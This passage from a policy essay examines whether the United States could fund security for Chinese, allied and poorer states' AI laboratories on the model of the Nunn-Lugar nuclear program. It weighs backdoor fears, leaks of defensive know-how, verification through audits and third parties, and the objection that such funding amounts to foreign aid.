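A more awkward objection is that defenses that keep criminals out of a Chinese laboratory may also keep out American intelligence agencies, which have good reason to want to know how advanced its models are. The United States might also want to be able to disable a dangerous project in a crisis, and the same defenses could make that harder. The nuclear program raised this problem much less, because American inspectors and contractors often learned more about Russian sites by working there.

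Supporters could answer that security comes in levels. IFP's program aims for the highest level, which is meant to stop nearly all attackers. A foreign program could aim for a lower level that would stop criminal gangs and less capable states but not the best intelligence agencies. This would protect against the thieves that both countries fear most. But Beijing would be very hard to persuade, since it would assume that Washington had left itself a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues list backdoors among the risks of cooperation between rivals, and suggest developing shared tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. That would make a backdoor harder to hide, but an agency that knew of a flaw others had missed could still keep it secret.

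The benefit would also have to be renewed more often than it was in Russia. Once a contractor had destroyed a silo, nobody had to pay for it again, but a laboratory keeps training new models, and each needs protection. Older models become less worth stealing as similar ones become public. A donor could therefore not finish the job and leave the way the United States largely did in Ukraine. Congress would be funding a service with no obvious end, which is much easier to attack as foreign aid.

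#### What the help would reveal

American contractors cut up a Russian bomber without revealing much about how the United States protected its own weapons, but engineers who secured a Chinese AI laboratory might give away a great deal. If they installed the defenses that American laboratories use, Chinese intelligence could study those defenses for weaknesses. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on relations with China that China may want American training methods and practical know-how as well as model weights. Engineers could reveal some of this knowledge simply by talking about their work.

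Attackers may not need to enter the building. War on the Rocks (2025) described an attack in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power use of the hardware that ran it. An engineer has to understand such an attack to defend a laboratory against it, and someone who understands the defense is well placed to look for American laboratories that lack it.

Ding's research, as summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, suggests that states can share complex safety technology only through close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The first permissive action links were simple enough to avoid this problem. Defenses for a modern AI laboratory involve chips, software, buildings and staff, so they look much more like the complex technologies in Ding's research.

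The best reply is that good security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for flaws, and users keep only their keys private. A donor could limit its help to published methods, which the recipient could use without learning how any particular American laboratory had set up its defenses. But this is a much better argument for standards than for funding, because a rich rival can hire its own engineers to install public methods.

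RAND had a broader worry that safety research often helps developers build stronger models. Its examples were methods for training and studying models, not for securing them. Security work seems less likely to have this effect, because securing a model does not make it more capable. That makes security one of the safer technical subjects to discuss with a rival, as long as the talks avoid how either side trains its models.

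#### Audits and certifications

A scorecard for AI security, like the one for Russian warhead storage, could list locks installed and staff trained, but not thefts prevented. The problem would be worse with AI, because a laboratory might not know that someone had copied its weights.

An inspector could at least check that the equipment was in place. Bucknall and colleagues warn, however, that inspectors in a data center could learn about its hardware and vulnerabilities, including its security systems. The most convincing test of a laboratory's defenses is to try to break in, and no government would let a rival's agents try that at its best laboratory. The United States would probably not accept such visits in return, since it kept Russian inspectors out of some of its chemical weapons sites.

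A trusted third party could do part of the work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that outsiders might confirm a laboratory's security without gaining access to the weights, and cite nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. They also describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each side knew in advance what the other could see. For an AI inspection, the two governments could similarly agree on a short list of questions and on instruments that collect only the information needed to answer them. Tools of this kind for AI hardware are still at an early stage and not yet ready for a donor to use.

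Certifying the recipient's wider conduct would be even harder than it was for Russia. Congress would probably want assurances that the laboratory did not work for the Chinese military. Members might also want assurances about surveillance and human rights, since Hawley's bill bans investment in AI companies that help with surveillance or have a part in human rights abuses. American officials could rarely be sure about any of these. A president would then have to certify conduct he could not verify, or let the program stop, as it did for Russia in 2002.

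Congress could avoid this problem by requiring reports that do not hold up the money, as it already does for threat reduction work in China. A security program could also use conditions that concern the project itself, such as releasing each payment only after an agreed inspector had confirmed that the last set of equipment was working. Russia accepted a similar limit at Mayak. Such conditions would not satisfy members who object to China's government, but an official could honestly certify that they had been met.

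### Allies and poorer states

Most of these objections weaken when the recipient is an ally. If American help let a British or French laboratory spend more on computing power, it might annoy American companies, but it would not threaten the United States. American agencies would also have less need to spy on the laboratory, since they could often get the information by asking. Trust already exists in some cases, and Bucknall and colleagues cite joint testing of AI models by the American and British AI safety institutes.

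American developers use data centers in allied countries, so a break-in there could expose American model weights. Paying to secure those data centers would protect an American asset, so the objection that the payment is foreign aid would be weak.

Paying for security at allies' laboratories is hard to justify when those allies are rich enough to pay for it themselves. The Trump administration has already cited burden sharing as a reason to cut the nuclear program, and it could easily make the same argument about AI. Supporters could instead propose joint research and common standards, with each country paying for its own laboratories. This would fit the Hoover paper's idea of an allied defense and give Congress little to call a gift. A subsidy might still make sense for a small company with an unusually dangerous model, but it would more naturally come from the ally's own government.

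Poorer states are the closest match to the original case for Nunn-Lugar. They are unlikely to train the most advanced models soon, but they may host data centers that run models for others, and thieves could steal the models' weights from those centers. A government with a small budget may have no plan to pay for strong security. In that case, American help would free little money for other uses and would mostly buy protection that would not otherwise exist. The Brookings collection also considers whether coordination between Washington and Beijing would be enough to prevent misuse, or whether other countries would need help to build their own capacity.

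Such a program would have its own problems. A data center that serves several countries might hold Chinese models as well as American ones, and each owner would worry about who had installed the security. American security methods could also leak through a state with weak institutions. A rival could claim that the protected site was an American spying or weapons project, as in the dispute over Ukraine's biological laboratories, and the United States would find it hard to disprove this if nobody could inspect the program.

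The donor could reduce these problems by making two choices at the start. It could fund locks, guards and training but refuse to fund more computing power, because extra chips would let a thief or an unfriendly government do more with the site. It could also publish what it had paid for at each site, without describing the defenses in detail. In Ukraine, such an account would have made Russia's accusations easier to answer, though it would not have stopped them.
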